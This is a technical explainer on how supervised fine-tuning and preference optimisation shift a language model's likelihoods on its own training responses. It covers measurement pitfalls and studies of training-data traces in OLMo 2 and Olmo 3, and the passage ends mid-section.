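# How post-training changes a language model's likelihoods on its own training data

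## What does it mean to compare two models' likelihoods on the same response?

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are the words, word fragments and punctuation marks in the model's fixed vocabulary. In pretraining, by far the longer of two phases, developers train the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, papers, code and other text. The result is called a base model. In post-training, they train the base model to answer questions and follow instructions, and the result is called a post-trained model.

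Both models still assign probabilities to text, so anyone who has both can give them the same prompt and response and compare how probable the response is under each. Post-training often raises the probability of responses in its own training data by less than the large increase one would expect, and sometimes lowers it. Explaining this requires knowing what each stage of post-training optimizes and what the comparison measures.

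### From base model to post-trained model

A base model is trained to continue text, so it may keep going after it has answered a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly began with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the weekday on which 2009 began.

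Newer base models can already have seen plenty of text that looks like an assistant's answer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and intermediate versions are all public. The base model went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then a further 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" that deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning to prepare it for post-training.

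Post-training usually applies three methods in order. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model prompts with written responses and train it to raise the likelihood of those responses. In preference optimisation, they give it pairs of responses to the same prompt, one rated better (the preferred response) and one rated worse (the rejected response), and train it to raise the preferred response's likelihood relative to the rejected one's. The most common method for doing this on a fixed dataset is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed as a simpler alternative to an older procedure that needed a separate model to score responses.

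The last method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced. The model writes its own response to a prompt such as a maths problem, a program checks the answer, and training reinforces the responses that pass. This stage uses no pre-written response as a target, so it changes the likelihood of dataset responses only as a side effect.

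### What a training mixture holds

The data for a stage of post-training is a training mixture, a collection of datasets that the developers combine in chosen proportions. Few companies publish their mixtures, but Ettinger and colleagues published theirs under the name Dolci. The part for their ordinary chat model, Olmo 3 Instruct, has 2,152,112 prompts for SFT and 259,922 for DPO.

| Kind of prompt | Main sources | SFT prompts | DPO prompts |
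|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles and verifiable reasoning | new datasets | 470,454 | – |
| Chat and precise instructions | WildChat, OpenAssistant, new prompts with checkable constraints | 446,371 | 72,465 |
| Coding | Python problems, Evol CodeAlpaca | 328,614 | 41,647 |
| Mathematics | Tülu 3 problems, OpenMathInstruct 2 | 269,937 | 27,089 |
| Tool use | new dataset | 227,579 | – |
| Safety | WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix, CoCoNot | 110,295 | 26,671 |
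| Science | OpenThoughts3, SciRIFF | 103,825 | 35,008 |
| Multilingual | Aya | 99,987 | 6,523 |
| Classic language tasks, tables, fixed answers | FLAN, TableGPT | 95,050 | 17,338 |
| Multi-turn conversations | new datasets | – | 10,000 |
| Prompts absent from SFT | UltraFeedback, DaringAnteater | – | 23,181 |

The SFT mixture includes 302,406 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. People wrote those prompts, but other language models wrote a large share of the responses in the mixture. Ettinger and colleagues replaced the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers in older datasets with answers from GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. The Tülu 3 maths problems and their solutions are both synthetic. Lambert and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of imaginary people and had it invent a problem to suit each one, then write the solution.

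The preference pairs are even more artificial. In many of them, the preferred response comes from Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, and the rejected response comes from Qwen3 0.6B, a model in the same family about a fiftieth the size. For others, GPT-4.1 rated responses from a pool of models, and the lowest-rated one became the rejected response. Measuring whether Olmo 3 Instruct assigns these responses a higher probability than its base model did therefore mostly measures how far it has moved towards the way other models write.

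The team used benchmark scores to choose the proportions. They started from a mix of 100,000 examples, added one category at a time and measured the effect on an earlier model, OLMo 2. Extra maths data raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 6.6 to 14.2. Extra instruction-following data raised the score on a test of that skill from 61.7 to 74.1 but lowered a coding score from 23.2 to 14.6.

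The difference between the base model's and Olmo 3 Instruct's likelihoods on a Dolci response includes the effects of two SFT mixtures. The SFT stage of Olmo 3 Instruct started from a sister model, rather than the base model, because this raised the average benchmark score of a trial version from 44.5 to 47.8. The sister model had already gone through SFT on about 2.27 million examples with long written-out reasoning.

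### The likelihood of a response

Write x for the prompt and y for a response of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ. At each position the model computes a probability for the next token, given the prompt and the response so far. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response. Since a product of several hundred numbers below one is absurdly small, everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

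log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This quantity is the conditional log-likelihood of the response, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is never positive, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the response. The response is fixed during the calculation, so the model generates no text. It assigns a probability to each token given the actual earlier tokens, even where it would have chosen different ones.

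The likelihood gain is the difference between the two models on the same response:

gain = log P_post(y | x) − log P_base(y | x)

A negative gain is a loss. A gain of one nat means that the response has become about 2.72 times as probable.

For example, a prompt might ask for the capital of France, and the response might be "The capital is Paris", which we can treat as four tokens.

| Token | Base probability | Post-trained probability | Gain (nats) |
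|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.79 |
| capital | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Paris | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The total gain is 1.95 nats, so the response is seven times as probable as before. The first token accounts for 1.79 nats of this, and the probability of the token that carries the fact has not changed. After a question, a base model spreads its probability over many continuations, such as another question, a list of options, or a comment from somebody else. Post-training has concentrated that probability on starting an answer.

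Totals grow with length, so people often divide by the number of tokens. Here the per-token gain is 0.49 nats. The other common figure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token:

perplexity = exp(−log P(y | x) / n)

A lower perplexity means the model predicts the response better. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would make the model as uncertain at each step, on average. In the example, it falls from 2.19 to 1.35.

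Averaging over tokens can make a change concentrated in a few of them look negligible. Suppose the response went on for another 36 tokens, each with probability 0.90 under both models. The total gain would still be 1.95 nats and the response would still be seven times as probable, but the per-token gain would shrink to 0.05 nats and perplexity would go from 1.19 to 1.13. Readers therefore need to know which of these figures a paper reports before judging the size of the change. The figures also depend on how the text is formatted for each model, especially on the chat template, the special tokens that mark who is speaking.

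### What SFT and DPO push on

The SFT loss, the number that training tries to make small, is simply the negative of the log-likelihood, averaged over the dataset. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, a study of how post-training shifts the opinions that models express, write it as:

SFT loss = −average of log P(y | x)

The base model's log-likelihood on a given response is fixed, so lowering the SFT loss on the training responses is the same as raising the average likelihood gain on them. If that gain is small after SFT, either the training was light or there was little room to raise the likelihood.

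There are two ways to average likelihood gains over a dataset. Averaging within each response and then across responses gives a ten-token reply as much weight as a thousand-token one, while pooling all the tokens gives the longer reply a hundred times as much weight. The two results can differ a good deal when response lengths vary. The same choice arises in training. Lambert and colleagues found that their training software gave different weightings depending on how it split up a batch, and that this largely explained why their models did worse than models trained on other set-ups. They switched to a sum over tokens, which weights every token equally.

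DPO works on something else. Its loss compares the model in training with a reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the SFT model from which DPO started. For each response, take the log ratio:

r(y) = log P(y | x) − log P_ref(y | x)

This is a likelihood gain too, except that the reference model stands where the base model stood. The loss for a dataset of pairs is:

DPO loss = −average of log σ( β · [ r(preferred) − r(rejected) ] )

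Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference.

The two log ratios enter only through their difference, and the reason lies in how Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss. They began with the older procedure, in which a model tries to earn a high reward without straying far from the reference model. The best solution to that problem multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, this gives the reward in terms of the model:

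reward(x, y) = β · r(y) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is the rescaling constant, and computing it would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible. But in the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of human preferences, the chance that someone prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the responses' rewards. Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels, leaving the DPO loss.

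The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. At the start of training the model equals the reference, so both log ratios are zero and the loss on a pair is log 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, if the preferred response then gains 5 nats and the rejected one loses 5, the difference is 10 and the loss drops to 0.31. If the preferred response instead loses 5 nats and the rejected one loses 15, the difference is still 10 and the loss still drops to 0.31. The preferred response has become about 148 times as probable in the first case and about 148 times less probable in the second. In practice, the preferred response often loses likelihood while the loss improves.

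The gradient is the direction in which each training step moves the model. Rafailov and colleagues describe its two terms as raising the likelihood of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one. The preferred response may still not end up more likely, because the terms for the rejected response and for all the other pairs change the same parameters. The gradient also carries a weight that is larger for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. In the example above, the weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27 once the difference reaches 10, so pairs that the model already separates well have less effect on training. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

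Some developers use a variant of DPO that divides each log ratio by the length of its response, so that it compares per-token gains over the reference model instead of total gains. Like plain DPO, it constrains only the difference between the two responses' gains. In an early comparison by Lambert and colleagues, this was the only version that beat the SFT model it started from, with an average benchmark score of 57.3, compared with 55.7 for the SFT model and 55.2 for plain DPO.

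Log ratios add across training stages, so a DPO model's log ratio against its base model is the log ratio from SFT plus the log ratio from DPO. If a response gained 40 nats in SFT and then lost 5 in DPO, the overall gain is 35, and comparing only the first and last models would not reveal the loss. Where developers publish the model after each stage, as with Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, one can compute each stage's contribution separately.

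### What an average gain measures

Suppose the responses in a dataset are drawn from a distribution D(y | x), which gives the probability that the data source would produce response y to prompt x. For the Tülu 3 maths problems, D is roughly GPT-4o's distribution over solutions. Under this assumption, the average gain over the dataset has an exact meaning.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution stands in for another. KL(data || model) is the average, over responses drawn from the data, of log D(y | x) − log P(y | x), where D is the data distribution and P is the model's. This is how much lower the model's log-likelihood is, on average, than that of a perfect model of the data. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. It grows large when the model gives low probability to responses that the data contains, but probability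 on responses that the data never contains raises it only by leaving less for the others.

Now start from the average gain, and add and subtract log D(y | x) inside the average:

average gain = average of [ log P_post(y | x) − log P_base(y | x) ]

= average of [ log D(y | x) − log P_base(y | x) ] − average of [ log D(y | x) − log P_post(y | x) ]

= KL(data || base) − KL(data || post-trained)

The average gain measures how much closer post-training has moved the model to the data. A negative average means post-training has moved it further away.

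This is useful because we can't compute either divergence alone. We have samples from D but no formula for it. In the difference, log D cancels, leaving only the two models' log-likelihoods. A single model's perplexity mixes the model's own shortcomings with the data's built-in unpredictability, which the gain removes. If half of the responses in a dataset open with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", for no reason visible in the prompt, even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.69 nats on that token.

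The identity also caps the average gain at KL(data || base), the base model's divergence from the data, because KL(data || post-trained) cannot be negative. If the base model was already trained on a lot of instruction data, the gain may be small even if post-training changes the model's behaviour a lot.

If we average over the responses the model trained on, with one response per prompt, then D puts all its weight on that one response, and a model can close the distance by memorising it. To test whether the model has moved closer to the source itself, we can average over held-out responses, which come from the same source but were not used in training.

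A gain means only that the model fits the data in question better. In the capital of France example, suppose that only three responses are possible: "Paris", "The capital is Paris", and "Paris" followed by another quiz question. The instruction data contains the first two, half the time each. The base model gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the post-trained model gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. On the instruction data, the average gain is log 4, or 1.39 nats, out of a possible 1.61. On a collection of quiz sheets, where the third response is always the right continuation, the same two models show a loss of 1.39 nats, even though both models always answer Paris.

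## How must the comparison be set up for the numbers to be trustworthy?

The likelihood gain is the post-trained model's log-likelihood minus the base model's, and formatting alone can shift either one by many nats. The result also depends on which checkpoint is used as the base model. A gain on the training responses means little unless it is compared with the gain on similar responses that the model did not train on.

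### Chat templates and end tokens

A post-trained model reads conversations in a chat template. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025), a paper on the pitfalls of evaluating base models, notes that the template's special tokens are not expected to occur in pretraining data. A base model has therefore learned nothing about them, and placing them before a response can make the tokens that follow less probable. Post-training removes this disadvantage, so if both models are scored with the template, the measured gain in likelihood includes the effect of learning the template.

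While preparing Olmo 3's midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues trained trial models on instruction data from Tülu 3, with and without the template's special tokens. Including the tokens lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 49.43 to 0. A version with the same template written in ordinary words scored 46.02. The score dropped mainly because the models wrote special tokens into their answers, which broke the software that extracted the final number. The team joined the messages with blank lines instead, so the finished base model was trained on conversations but never on the template.

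Suppose a base model gives a response a log-likelihood of −120 nats after a plain-text prompt and −150 after the same prompt in the chat template, while the post-trained model gives it −115 and −100. The gain is then 50 nats if both models get the template, 5 if both get plain text, and 20 if each gets the format it handles better. Of the 50 nats, 30 come from the base model's trouble with unfamiliar markers. The 5 is too low because plain text isn't the format in which the post-trained model learned to answer. The 20 is the best single figure, but publishing all four log-likelihoods shows how much the gain depends on the format.

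SFT also trains the model to predict a special token that ends the response. A base model may give that token almost no probability, since the text it trained on often continued after an answer. If the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.99, the token adds 6.9 nats. In the capital of France example, the four tokens of the answer gained 1.95 nats, so the end token would account for more than three quarters of the total gain. Learning when to stop is a real effect of post-training, but a paper should report it separately from improvements in predicting the content of answers.

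### Token boundaries, totals and rounding

Both models must score exactly the same response tokens. Tokenisers usually treat a word after a space as a different token from the same word after a line break, so changing the layout of the prompt can change the first token of the response, which accounted for most of the gain in the example. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, a study of the traces that training documents leave in OLMo 2, avoided this problem by converting each document to tokens once and giving the stored tokens to every model.

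Comparisons between model families need a different unit. For OLMo 2, the Allen Institute switched to a larger vocabulary borrowed from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues report in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). A larger vocabulary usually cuts the same sentence into fewer tokens, so per-token figures for OLMo 1 and OLMo 2 are not comparable. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes solves this:

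bits per byte = −log P(y | x) / (number of bytes × log 2)

Summing log-likelihoods over a long response can turn a tiny difference per token into a large total. Banaei and colleagues ran the same model through two pieces of software at the usual 16-bit precision. The average log-likelihood per token typically differed by 0.0002 nats, and by 0.0029 for the worst document. Over 1,000 tokens, a difference of 0.0029 adds up to 2.9 nats, which would make a response look 18 times as probable even though only the rounding had changed.

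### A bare prompt or a few examples

A base model given a bare question has to infer what kind of document it is continuing. Chan and colleagues point out that good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers. They found such passages in OLMo 2's pretraining data, including a demonstration of a common mistake in supply-and-demand analysis. After "Answer:", a base model might therefore continue with a wrong option and an explanation of why it is wrong. They conclude that a base model's output may not be a genuine attempt to answer, so it is poor evidence of how well the model can reason.

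Likelihoods have the same weakness. The probability of a correct answer depends partly on how probable the model finds it that the document is one that gives correct answers. Developers usually deal with this by putting a few solved examples before the question, as Walsh and colleagues did when they tested OLMo 2's base models on benchmarks. Doing the same here splits the gain into two parts:

gain = [ log P_base(y | examples, x) − log P_base(y | x) ] + [ log P_post(y | x) − log P_base(y | examples, x) ]

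The first bracket is the gain from the examples alone, without any training. The second is the post-trained model's remaining advantage. In the capital of France example, suppose a few solved questions raise the base model's probability for "The" from 0.10 to 0.50 and change nothing else. The first bracket is then 1.61 nats and the second is 0.34 nats.

The split depends on the examples, which should come from other prompts in the same dataset and be checked for phrases the base model can copy into the response. The second bracket can be negative, because five examples in one writer's style may give the base model more information about that style than the post-trained model learned from a mixture of many writers.

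### What the base model has already trained on

Many models released as "base" have already trained on instruction data. OLMo 2's pretraining ended with a stage that Walsh and colleagues call mid-training, which used a smaller, selected mixture of data. The mixture included FLAN (a large collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions), questions and answers from Stack Exchange, synthetic maths problems made for Tülu 3, and GSM8K's training questions. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for identifying training data, lists FLAN as 16.6% of the 50-billion-token version of the mixture, or about 8.3 billion tokens.

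Olmo 3 went further, including 5.0 billion tokens from FLAN and 1.1 billion from the Tülu 3 SFT data in its 100 billion tokens of midtraining, according to Ettinger and colleagues. About 8.3 billion more were written-out reasoning, much of it by other language models. The Tülu 3 portion alone contained 1.45 million documents, compared with 2.15 million prompts in the SFT mixture of Olmo 3 Instruct. The last stage of pretraining, which taught the model to handle long documents, drew two thirds of its tokens from the midtraining mixture.

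The two collections also overlap. FLAN and Tülu 3 problems both appear in the SFT mixture of Olmo 3 Instruct, so the base model may already have been trained on some of the responses we might use to measure a gain. That would leave less room for post-training to raise their likelihood.

The instruction data also made the base model better at ordinary tests. Ettinger and colleagues compared two midtraining runs of equal length, one with the instruction and reasoning data and one without. The average score was 50.7 with the data and 48.8 without it, and the maths score was 48.7 with it and 43.1 without.

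Scoring a checkpoint from before midtraining avoids this problem. Both OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 have public intermediate checkpoints, so one can measure how much of the movement towards instruction data happened before the "base" release and how much happened after it. Researchers need to specify the exact checkpoint, because Banaei and colleagues found that the default download of OLMo 2's smallest model matched neither the end of pretraining nor the end of any of the three midtraining runs.

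### Gains on the item and gains on everything like it

If a model trains on 500 maths solutions by GPT-4o, the likelihood of those 500 goes up. The likelihood of a 501st solution by GPT-4o will probably go up as well, although the model never trained on it. The rise on the 501st is a domain-wide gain, which comes from training on similar text. Anything extra on the first 500 is an item-specific gain, which comes from training on those exact responses. With a matched held-out response for each trained one, a second subtraction separates them:

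item-specific gain = average of [ gain(trained response) − gain(held-out response) ]

The domain-wide gain is the average gain on the held-out responses alone. The extra gain on the training responses is also real, but only the domain-wide gain carries over to new prompts.

Banaei and colleagues made the cleanest measurement of the two so far. They took OLMo 2 1B after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and re-ran its official mid-training stage of 50 billion tokens. A seed fixes the order of the data, so they could repeat the Allen Institute's run with the same text in the same order, except where they inserted their own documents. The Institute's released model was the control.

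The researchers grouped candidate documents by source and length, ordered them by how well the model already predicted them, and paired neighbours. For each of 7,814 pairs, they chose at random which document to insert and which to hold out. Most of the documents were arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. The inserted text made up only 0.135% of the training tokens. The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was added once. For these pairs, the researchers had removed any document that shared a passage of 40 words or more with OLMo 2's earlier training data, all of which they searched.

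For each document, they subtracted the control's log-likelihood per token from that of the re-trained model. This differs slightly from the likelihood gain defined earlier, because the control is a parallel version of the re-trained model, not an earlier one. The inserted documents gained 0.0221 nats per token more than their held-out partners, and the inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs. One exposure therefore made each token about 2% more probable, on average.

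The held-out documents also became more likely. ArXiv papers that neither model had trained on gained 0.0421 nats per token, and inserting a paper added only a further 0.0232. Measuring only the inserted arXiv papers would have made the effect of insertion look almost three times as large as it was. Held-out Wikipedia pages gained 0.0107 nats per token and Stack Exchange posts 0.0066. Held-out arXiv papers probably gained the most because arXiv supplied 90% of the inserted tokens.

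Some of that shift could come from the two runs' different hardware and software settings, as Banaei and colleagues acknowledge. The order of the data is a less likely cause. Two official runs that used the same data in different orders differed by an average of only 0.0001 nats per token on text that neither had trained on.

The study also shows how the choice between totals and averages changes how large an effect looks. Training on an inserted arXiv paper once had an effect of 0.0232 nats per token. The papers averaged about 8,700 tokens, so the total is roughly 200 nats per paper, which sounds enormous.

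The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. Two copies of an arXiv paper raised its likelihood by 0.0396 nats per token more than its partner's, eight copies by 0.1593 and 32 copies by 0.7258. This matters for instruction data, because SFT often goes through the dataset twice.

The standard deviation across pairs was 0.0309, larger than the average effect, so the gain on one document is very weak evidence of whether the model trained on it. A cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of held-out documents caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. A group of pairs is much more informative, and 13 pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

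That number depends on such a close control. When Banaei and colleagues used the checkpoint from before mid-training instead, they needed 87 pairs. A likelihood gain is this kind of before-and-after comparison, so it needs far more data to pick out an item-specific effect of the same size. The test also depends on proper matching. When they compared 13 held-out arXiv papers with held-out Stack Exchange posts, the test falsely detected training on the papers in more than 99.9% of trials.

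### How much of the trace survives post-training

Banaei and colleagues then put both models through OLMo 2's official post-training, with the same data in the same order. They scored the documents as plain text, without a chat template, so the numbers would be comparable across stages.

| After | Extra gain of inserted documents (nats per token) | Share of mid-training value |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 0.0221 | 100% |
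| SFT | 0.0155 | 70% |
| DPO | 0.0199 | 90% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 89% |

SFT removed almost a third of the effect and DPO restored most of what was lost, so comparing only the first and last models would have missed both changes. The average effect changed much less than the effects for particular documents. A pair's effect before post-training had a correlation of 0.59 with its effect after SFT and 0.32 with its effect after the full recipe.

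These documents were part of the mid-training data, not the instruction data. The table shows what happens to the traces of ordinary papers and web pages when the model is later trained on other data. It doesn't measure how strong a trace SFT and DPO leave on their own training responses.

### How visible the post-training data itself is

In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) investigated this with Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model. They ran each stage of post-training at full scale on the Olmo 3 Instruct data, including 170,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Before each stage, they set aside 250 items each from maths, coding, instruction following and general questions. They then tested whether the model's likelihoods could be used to distinguish these held-out items from 250 trained ones in the same area.

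They report the results as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen trained item scores higher than a randomly chosen held-out one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The table averages their results over the four areas. The second column subtracts the perplexity under the checkpoint taken before the stage, so it is closely related to the per-token likelihood gain. The third makes the same kind of comparison using only the least likely fifth of the tokens.

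| Stage | Perplexity after the stage | Change in perplexity | Change on the least likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

SFT leaves a visible trace in the likelihoods of individual training examples. Subtracting the earlier checkpoint's likelihoods makes this trace clearer, because some responses are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them. The trace is also clearer in the tokens the model finds hardest to predict, probably because averaging over all tokens dilutes a change in a few.

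After DPO, trained and held-out items look the same. With 250 items on each side, chance can move an AUC by about 0.05, so these figures cannot rule out a very faint trace. Zhang and colleagues also tried a method built for preference data, which subtracts the rejected response's log ratio from the preferred response's. DPO trains the model to increase this difference, yet the method's AUC was only 0.52.

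DPO changed the likelihoods, as the gap between preferred and rejected responses widened steadily during training. An AUC near 0.5 means that DPO affected held-out pairs from the same source about as much as the trained pairs. By this measure, its effect was almost entirely domain-wide.

Zhang and colleagues scored slightly different text at each stage. For SFT, they scored the question and response together, although SFT normally trains only on the response, so including the question may have weakened the signal. For DPO, they scored the question with the preferred response. For reinforcement learning, they scored the question alone because the dataset contains no response. Training never rewards the model for predicting questions, so a result at chance is unsurprising for that stage.

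SFT examples also become harder to detect as the dataset grows. Perplexity alone separated trained from held-out items with an AUC of 0.79 with 10,000 training examples, but only 0.62 with a million. Small fine-tuning experiments therefore make individual items look much easier to detect than they are after full-scale post-training. Later training stages have less effect than dataset size. In a small-scale run where SFT items were easy to detect, a method that uses only the most surprising tokens identified them with an AUC of 0.857 after SFT, 0.849 after DPO and 0.844 after reinforcement learning.

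As with the arXiv papers, poorly matched groups produced a stronger signal than any real one. Zhang and colleagues found that perplexity separated held-out maths items from held-out general questions with an AUC of 0.95, although the model had trained on neither.

Separating trained from held-out items does not require subtracting the true base model's likelihoods. Those of an unrelated model can also work, because the subtraction only has to correct for how hard each text is to predict. In a run with a million SFT examples, the base model gave an average AUC of 0.70, while Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, an unrelated model from Meta, gave 0.74. Measuring the total gain in likelihood still requires the actual base model.

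### A design that answers the question

The held-out responses need the most care. Researchers who control the training run can pair similar responses from the same source and randomly hold out one from each pair before training begins. For a finished model such as Olmo 3 Instruct, researchers can instead take unused prompts from one of its training data sources, such as WildChat, and have the model that wrote the training responses answer them in the same way.

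Two checks show whether the trained and held-out items match closely enough. The first is to train simple text classifiers, with no access to the language model, to tell the two groups apart. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the best classifiers did barely better than guessing, with average AUCs of 0.52 to 0.53. The second is to score both groups with a model trained on neither. One set of pairs in the study by Banaei and colleagues failed this check badly. The inserted papers in that set came from LaTeX source files and their held-out partners from PDFs, and the control model's scores separated the two with an AUC of 0.84. The difference disappeared once the team put both groups into the same format.

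The formatting of a trained response also has to match what the model trained on. When Banaei and colleagues scored PDF versions of the inserted LaTeX papers, only about a third of the item-specific gain remained, though with a wide margin of error. Smaller changes, such as replacing curly quotation marks or stripping the Markdown from an instruction dataset, could also hide part of a gain.

With the two sets ready, researchers can store the response tokens once and score them under every checkpoint, both in plain text and in the chat template. They should keep the end token's score separate and score the responses under the base model a second time with solved examples in the prompt. For each stage, they can report the average gain on held-out responses and the extra gain on trained ones, in total and per token. For Olmo 3 Instruct, there are seven checkpoints to score: the ends of pretraining,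 midtraining and the long-document stage, the sister model trained on written-out reasoning, and the models after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

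## How does supervised fine-tuning change the likelihood of the responses it trains on?

SFT clearly raises the likelihood of the responses it trains on when it makes many passes over a small dataset. But after a single pass over a large dataset, the likelihoods can look almost the same as before, partly because the base model already predicts most of the tokens well, and training has little effect on tokens that are already probable.

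### What one step does to one token

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum. If the target (the token that comes next in the training response) has probability p, the SFT loss on it is −log p. A training step of size η, applied directly to the logits, makes these changes:

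change in the target's logit = η(1 − p)

change in any other token's logit = −η × (that token's probability)

The less probable the target, the more its logit rises. If only two tokens are possible, the other one has probability 1 − p, so its logit falls by as much as the target's rises, and the gap between them widens by 2η(1 − p). For a small step, log p grows by (1 − p) times that amount:

gain ≈ 2η(1 − p)²

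A target with probability 0.1 therefore gains about 1.62η nats, while one with probability 0.9 gains about 0.02η, or 81 times less. More training cannot close this gap. Because log p cannot exceed zero, the target at 0.9 can gain at most 0.11 nats, while the target at 0.1 can gain up to 2.30. In the capital of France example, the base model gave "The" a probability of 0.1 and "Paris" a probability of 0.9, so SFT would mostly raise the probability of the opening word.

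Real training data show the same pattern. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the probabilities of training tokens before and after fine-tuning. SFT generally raised them, but mainly for the least probable tokens, and the most probable ones barely changed. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports a related pattern in text the models did not train on. It compares fine-tuned models with their base models on competition maths problems from AIME 2024. At positions where the two models' predictions differed strongly, SFT promoted tokens with low base-model probability more often than reinforcement learning did.

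### How much probability the targets already have

How much fine-tuning can raise the likelihood of its training responses depends on the subject. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured the average probability that base models gave to the tokens of training responses before fine-tuning, using worked maths solutions, medical reasoning and puzzles built from letters drawn with keyboard characters.

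| Training data | Base models | Average probability of the target token |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeekMath 7B, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B | 0.76–0.81 |
| Medicine | Llama 3.1 8B and 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.50–0.59 |
| Letter puzzles | Llama 3.1 8B and 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B | 0.01–0.07 |

Llama 3.1 8B appears in all three rows, averaging about 0.8 for maths, 0.53 for medicine and 0.01 for the puzzles. Li and colleagues attribute the differences to pretraining. Meta reported that about a quarter of Llama 3's pretraining tokens were related to maths. The puzzles were probably absent from the pretraining data.

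In the maths data, between 73% and 81% of the tokens had a probability above 0.55, depending on the model. None of those tokens can gain more than 0.60 nats, so any large gain has to come from the other tokens.

The average token probability does not determine a response's log-likelihood, though. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with an average probability of 0.8. If every token has probability 0.8, the log-likelihood is −22 nats. If 80 tokens have probability 0.98 and 20 have probability 0.08, the average is still 0.8 but the log-likelihood is −52 nats, and the 20 improbable tokens account for 97% of it. Some of those tokens will be arbitrary choices of wording, which a model can learn to predict only by memorising the response.

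Li and colleagues also asked whether training should push hardest on the least probable tokens. They replaced the usual loss, −log p, with 1 − p. This multiplies the push on the target's logit by p, so targets with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 both get a push of 0.09η, instead of 0.9η and 0.1η. After one pass through the maths training data, Qwen2.5-Math 7B averaged 36.5 on five benchmarks with the new loss and 22.7 with the usual one, compared with 20.2 for the base model. The result reversed on the letter puzzles, where Qwen2.5 7B solved 35.2% after training with the usual loss and none after training with the new one.

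When the base model already does well on a subject, fitting the training tokens it gives the lowest probability can hurt its performance, but when it has learned almost nothing about the subject, it needs to learn those tokens. The new loss raised the average probability of the training tokens more in maths, and the usual loss raised it more on the puzzles, which matches the pattern in the benchmark scores.

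The new loss did not necessarily raise the log-likelihood of the maths responses, however. If one token rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and another falls from 0.1 to 0.001, their average probability goes up, but their total log-likelihood drops by 4.2 nats. *On the Generalization of SFT* proposes essentially the same loss and reports that training pushed the probabilities of some tokens towards one and others towards zero. The tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". A model can therefore become better at maths while predicting the exact wording of some of its training solutions less well.

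### One pass over a large mixture

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) most directly measured SFT's effect on the likelihood of instruction data, in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*. They fine-tuned models on 150,000 random examples from Tülu 2, a predecessor of the Tülu 3 mixture. Tülu 2 includes FLAN tasks, Open Assistant conversations and responses written by GPT-4. They then compared the log-probability per token of the training examples under the base and fine-tuned models, scoring each prompt on its own and each response given its prompt.

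| Model | Epochs | Learning rate | Responses after SFT | Prompts after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | largely unchanged | less likely |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | largely unchanged | less likely |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | changed | less likely |

The 1B and 3B Llama models behaved like the 8B model. Mistral was the exception, which is puzzling because its learning rate was a quarter of the others', and a lower rate should change the likelihoods less.

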